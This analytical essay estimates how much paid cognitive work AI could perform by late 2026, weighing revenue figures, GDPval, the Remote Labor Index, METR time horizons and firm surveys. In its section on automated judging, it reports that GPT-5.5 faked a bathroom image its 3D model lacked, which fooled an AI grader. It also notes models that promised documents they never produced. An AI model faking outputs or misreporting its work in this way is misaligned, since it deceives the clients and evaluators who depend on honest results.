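The $50 trillion figure is based on workers receiving half of world output, which is still about right for the United States at least. UA.News' *Labor's share of US economic output falls to record 52.8%* (2026), relaying a Fortune report, puts the US share at 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. Using that share instead of 50% would lower the result only from 0.27% to 0.26%.

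Revenue is a much weaker part of the calculation. The sum omits Google, every other developer, and AI that companies build for their own use. It also includes subscriptions that people use for homework or entertainment, and software that helps employees without replacing any of their work.

The biggest error comes from using the price of AI to value the work it does. Suppose an accounting firm pays $40 a week for software that does all the invoice matching a clerk used to do for $800. The software has automated $800 worth of work, but adds only $40 to the AI company's revenue. If AI companies charged a tenth of what people earn for the same work, $135 billion in sales would represent 2.7% of the world's paid work. For the same sales to represent 20%, they would have to charge about one seventy-fourth of what people earn, which is believable for translating an email but less so for designing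 a building.

Revenue also depends on what customers have already bought, while the 20% threshold depends on what they could profitably adopt within a year. The 0.27% is therefore almost certainly too low an estimate of what AI could do, and would stay too low for some time after AI reached the threshold.

### Professional documents, judged blind

A more direct method is to give AI some work and ask professionals to judge the result. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI paper, did this for 44 occupations. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American output. Within each sector, it includes the occupations with the highest total pay among those whose tasks are at least 60% digital. Workers in these 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

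People with an average of 14 years' experience in these occupations then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical-equipment company prepares a quote from a price list. In another, a supervisor at a firm of private investigators combines two field reports into one. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

For 220 of the tasks, other people in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's, without being told which was which. In 2025 they rated the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional 47.6% of the time. By February 2026 the top score was 74%, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI (Brand and Burnham, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro achieved this score by winning 60% of its comparisons and tying 14%.

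A score of 74% suggests that the AI's documents were, on average, better than the professionals', not that AI could do 74% of the tasks. With the same number of ties, two equally good accountants would each score 57% against the other, because each would win about half of the remaining comparisons. But an employer also cares about the worst documents, and a loss might mean a slightly untidy spreadsheet or one that nobody could use. Patwardhan and colleagues found that some models ignored the files they had received, or promised a document and never produced it.

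The judging was also less blind than intended, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok, xAI's model, sometimes referred to itself by name. Judges often disagreed about quality even when they couldn't guess the source. Two judges gave the same verdict only 71% of the time.

The test may understate what AI could do for an employer who put some effort into setting it up. More than half of the PDFs made by GPT-5 contained stray black squares until Patwardhan and colleagues told it to check its work carefully. These instructions alone raised its win rate by five percentage points. The researchers also improved the results with better tools and a step that chose the best of four attempts. Davidson's definition gives organisations up to a year to make such adjustments.

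In other ways the tasks are easier than real work. Each one comes with a full explanation of what to do, while an employee may spend much of the day finding that out. When the researchers removed some of the explanation, the AI did worse. The researchers also left out work that requires conversation, private data, specialised company software or a lot of unwritten knowledge. These omissions matter more than the black squares, because such work is a large part of most office jobs.

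### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on past projects bought from freelancers, mostly on the website Upwork. The agents get the same instructions and files that the freelancers used. One project is to make a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds from photographs. Another is to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for a particular group of instruments. The 240 projects took people an average of 29 hours and cost an average of $633, although half cost $200 or less.

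Human evaluators compare each result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as equally good. The *automation rate* is the percentage of projects that pass. The best score has risen quickly:

| Date | Best AI system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
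| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figure comes from a Dutch news report, Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). It quotes the Center for AI Safety, which runs the test with the data company Scale AI, as saying that the score doubles every three months and that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. The doubling has to stop soon, since two more would take the score above 100%. The latest jump also depends on a single model, as Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%.

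Some of the improvement comes from better test conditions. Brand and Burnham report that the first AI systems had only an hour for each project and little of the relevant software. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that systems tested by July had up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised drafts until it accepted them. Earlier models might have scored higher with the same help. The rise from 2.5% therefore exaggerates how much the models improved, but the newer conditions better show what an employer could get from AI today.

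The automation rate gives every project equal weight, while Davidson weights tasks by pay. Fable 5.2 completed about 99 of the 240 projects. If all 99 came from the cheaper half, they would account for less than 14% of the money clients paid. The actual share was probably higher, because expensive projects usually take people longer, and the Center for AI Safety found in July that AI was no less likely to succeed at long projects than at short ones.

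We shouldn't expect a person to score 100% either, because evaluators would sometimes prefer the original to a second freelancer's version. The score of 41.3% may therefore be closer to human performance than it looks. But the test includes only projects that AI can at least attempt from a written brief. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* excludes physical labour, work with clients such as tutoring and customer service, and projects whose results take a long time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. As Welingelichte Kringen points out, a score of 41% on these projects does not mean that AI can do 41% of all remote work.

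### Seventy points apart

In February 2026, the best AI scored 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Although the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index take people four times as long as GDPval tasks, length doesn't seem to explain the gap, because longer projects were found to be no harder for AI. For example, current models can't playtest a video game in real time, which is quick for a person, but they can make some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

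The type of work explains more. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, and its answers are usually documents or spreadsheets. The freelance projects mostly require images, video, sound or 3D models, and Brand and Burnham say AI is generally weaker at these. Scale Labs analysed early failures and found that 46% involved amateurish quality and 36% incomplete work, such as a truncated video. Others were inconsistent, such as a house that changed shape from one picture to the next. The AI also couldn't use programs such as Photoshop, because they don't run on the test computers.

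Clearer instructions may also have helped AI on GDPval. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* contrasts GDPval's detailed task descriptions with the looser ones that freelancers get from real clients. The difference is probably modest, because Mazeika and colleagues checked that each freelance project's brief and files contained enough information to finish the work.

A third test, APEX-Agents, separates some of these explanations. It has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and about 90% of the answers are text. People need only about two hours for each task, but the AI has to find the relevant files among many that belong to other clients or half-finished projects. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 30%, compared with 4% on the freelance projects. That is still far below the scores on GDPval, so sorting through untidy files may be difficult even when the work is mostly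 reading and writing. The comparison is imperfect, because the designers deliberately made these tasks hard for AI and used AI to grade them.

Developers can improve AI's visual work, and by November the freelance score had risen tenfold. Even perfect scores on all three tests would not cover most of the work surrounding a task. For example, a worker can ask an AI agent for an apartment's floor plan, but someone still has to notice that the client dislikes the kitchen. If AI reached perfect scores, Brand and Burnham expect workers would spend more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do.

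Evidence from a workplace supports this caution. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial of six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, including Fable 5.2, the model that completed 41% of the freelance projects. Epoch AI is a single research organisation with demanding work, so firms with simpler tasks might get better results.

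### What people use AI for

Another approach is to examine how people already use AI. Anthropic's Economic Index matches conversations with Claude to tasks on the US government's list of occupations. The first edition, published in February 2025, classified 43% of the conversations as automation rather than assistance. In 36% of occupations, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks.

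Neither figure measures the share of work that AI did. If 50 accountants ask Claude to draft a tax letter while 100,000 others write their own, the task still appears in the index. The 43% is a share of conversations with Claude, so it excludes work people do without AI. Programmers are also overrepresented among Claude's users. The index is better at showing which tasks people hand over to AI than how much of the economy those tasks make up.

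Surveys of firms have a similar limitation. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 22% of American firms told the Census Bureau in July 2026 that they used AI, up from 18% eight months earlier. This is a share of firms, so it can't be compared directly with Davidson's 20% threshold, which is a share of cognitive work. If all firms were the same size and the 22% each used AI for 5% of their cognitive work, AI would be used for only 1.1% of the total.

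Estimates are higher when researchers go through lists of tasks and judge which ones AI could affect. UA.News reports that Goldman Sachs analysts put the share of all working hours that AI could affect at 25%. They expect AI to displace only 6% to 7% of jobs if it raises productivity by 15% as firms adopt it.

Cohere's *AI Future of Work Evidence Gap* warns against relying on estimates of this kind. Policymakers at the International Monetary Fund and the European Parliament still cite the 2023 finding that 80% of American workers have tasks exposed to language models. That finding was based on one model's abilities and an American list of jobs, and it treated each job as a set of separate tasks, problems that make one another worse. For 2026, the estimate could be too low because models have improved greatly, or too high because a task can count as exposed even if AI only helps with it.

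Demand for human work is also an unreliable guide to what AI could do. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that AI-related freelance projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Clients are asking for new combinations of work, often with AI as part of the job, so they may spend more on freelancers in some fields even as AI becomes able to complete more of the projects they used to commission.

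### How often AI must succeed

AI may succeed at a task four times out of five, but so far we have treated each task as something it either can or cannot do. Davidson's AGI performs tasks as well as a human professional, but he doesn't specify how often a less capable system has to succeed at a task before it counts toward his percentages.

METR's measurements show how much this matters. It gives AI systems tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each takes a skilled person. A system's *time horizon* is the length of task at which it succeeds at a given rate, usually 50%. METR's first estimates for two models released in November 2025 were:

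| Model | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 32 minutes |

Claude's horizon was almost 11 times as long at a 50% success rate as at 80%. Requiring greater reliability also changed which model ranked first. METR estimates these horizons by fitting a curve to the results, and extending Claude's curve to 95% success would give a horizon of under two minutes. There is too little data to trust that extrapolation, but it illustrates how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises.

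Horizons have lengthened since then. In May 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure. This doesn't mean that AI can do half of all work lasting up to two working days. In the freelance results, success didn't depend on task length, which suggests that horizons measured on software tasks can't be applied to other kinds of work.

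How reliable AI needs to be depends partly on how easily someone can check its work. Suppose an employee checks every result and redoes the failures from scratch. Compared with doing everything herself, the fraction of her time she still needs is

checking time + (1 − success rate)

where checking time is a fraction of the time the task would take her. If AI succeeds 80% of the time and checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, she needs only 30% of her time. If it succeeds half the time and checking takes half as long, she saves nothing. Patwardhan and colleagues modelled the first kind of arrangement for GDPval and found that it could save experts both time and money.

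This is still partly assistance, because someone must check everything. AI takes over the whole task only when its work is reliable enough to use unchecked, or when other AI can catch the mistakes. Success rates on individual steps can also overstate how often AI completes a whole workflow. Signal65, a technology analysis firm, tested AI on sequences of office tasks. A model that completed 98.6% of single jobs finished only about 90% of five-step IT workflows, partly because the workflows also involved looking things up. Even at the 1.4% failure rate for single jobs, a company running 10,000 of them a month would have about 140 failures to find.

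People also make mistakes, so a fair standard is that AI should do a task at least as reliably as the professionals who now do it, and that its mistakes should be no more serious. A model that fails 1.4% of the time could take over from experienced staff who get 2% of jobs wrong, but not from staff who get 0.1% wrong. Tests seldom measure how often professionals fail at the same work, so we usually can't tell which case applies.

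### Above or below 20%

The measurements can't tell us directly whether AI has reached the 20% threshold, but we can ask what else would have to be true for each of them to imply that it has:

| Measurement | Result | AI has reached 20% if... |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | 0.27% of world pay | AI companies charge 1/74 of what people would earn for the same work |
| Firms using AI, Census Bureau | 22% | those firms could automate 91% of their cognitive work and no others could automate any |
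| Working hours AI could affect, Goldman Sachs | 25% | AI could do 80% of the affected work alone |
| Remote Labor Index, best model | 41.3% | 48% of cognitive work is like the freelance projects |
| Remote Labor Index, second-best model | 21.3% | 94% of cognitive work is like the freelance projects |
| GDPval, February 2026 | 74% | 27% of cognitive work is like the GDPval tasks |

The last three rows are based on the assumptions that the share of similar work AI could do equals its score on the test, and that it could do no other work. The third row is also based on the assumption that all working hours are paid equally.

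GDPval is the strongest evidence that AI has reached 20%. Its 44 occupations account for roughly 29% of the $10.5 trillion or so that American employees earned in 2024, slightly more than the 27% required. But AI would reach 20% only if nearly all the work in these occupations resembled the test. Some of it isn't digital, and much of the rest consists of meetings, calls and decisions about what to do next. If only 60% of the work resembled the test, AI could do about 13% of American paid work.

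Judging by the freelance results, AI has reached the 20% threshold only if almost half of cognitive work resembles the freelance projects, which seems unlikely. Cognitive work includes a nurse's observations, a teacher's decisions during a lesson and a plumber's diagnosis of a leak, none of which comes with a complete written brief. If a fifth of cognitive work resembled the projects, the best model could do about 8% of all cognitive work and the second-best about 4%.

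The evidence suggests that in late 2026 AI could perform well over 1% of cognitive work, but probably less than 20%. Estimates of 5% to 15% are easy to defend. An estimate below 1% is hard to justify because professionals so often prefer AI's documents to those of their colleagues. Putting the figure above 20% would require assuming that AI can do a great deal of work that no test has covered.

To reach the 20% threshold, AI must be able to do a fifth of the work, and there must also be enough chips to replace everyone doing it. Davidson expected the chip requirement to matter little, but the freelance tests give some reason to doubt that. In July, the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project, about 24% of what the average project had cost a client. At that ratio, AI would need about $2.4 trillion of computing a year to do a fifth of the world's cognitive work,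 almost 18 times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

That figure is probably much too high for cognitive work in general. The $150 was a limit rather than the average cost, and it reflected the company's prices rather than its expenses. Writing an email also takes far less computing than rendering a building. But if the first AI able to do a fifth of cognitive work is expensive to run, then for a time the world may not be able to run enough copies to automate that work.

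### What a direct measurement would take

Tests so far cover only a small part of the economy. *A benchmark map of the US economy*, by Mercor, the company that developed APEX-Agents, matched 29 benchmarks to the US government's list of occupations. The benchmarks covered 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5%, and 208 of 923 occupations. Coverage was best in computing and mathematics, at 29 of 36 occupations, and much worse in education, at 9 of 62. Mercor looked for benchmarks that AI hasn't yet mastered, so the map may omit some of the work that AI does best.

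Researchers could estimate the share of cognitive work AI can do from a random sample of 1,000 tasks, giving each task a chance of selection in proportion to what people earned for it in 2020. If AI could do 200 of them, the true share would probably be between 17.5% and 22.5%. Comparing two pieces of work on GDPval took an expert a little over an hour, so using three judges per task would take somewhat more than 3,000 hours, or about as much as two people work in a year.

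Replacing the human judges with AI would save money but could badly distort the result. When the Center for AI Safety tried it, an automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's freelance projects, while people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that its 3D model didn't show, which a judge could notice only by opening the model. The automated judge still ranked the AI systems in roughly the right order, so it could help track progress between more careful tests.

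Researchers would also need a second professional to do each task. Judges could then compare the AI's work with how much competent people's work normally varies, including how often they fail. To test the thinking part of manual jobs, an untrained person could wear a camera and follow the AI's instructions. If she could repair a leak as well as a plumber, apart from being slower with the tools, the AI would have done the cognitive part. Tasks that depend on private records or months of contact with a client would be harder to include, because researchers would need to work inside the organisations involved.

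Davidson's word "readily" is the hardest part to test, because an organisation that fails on the first day might still succeed within a year. The most convincing test would be to pay randomly chosen organisations to prioritise AI for a year, then measure how much paid cognitive work they could hand over without loss of quality. But the AI they used would be out of date by the time the results came in. If such a trial had started in October 2025, the best agent then available could have completed 2.5% of the freelance projects. Soon after the trial ended, a newer model could complete 41%.
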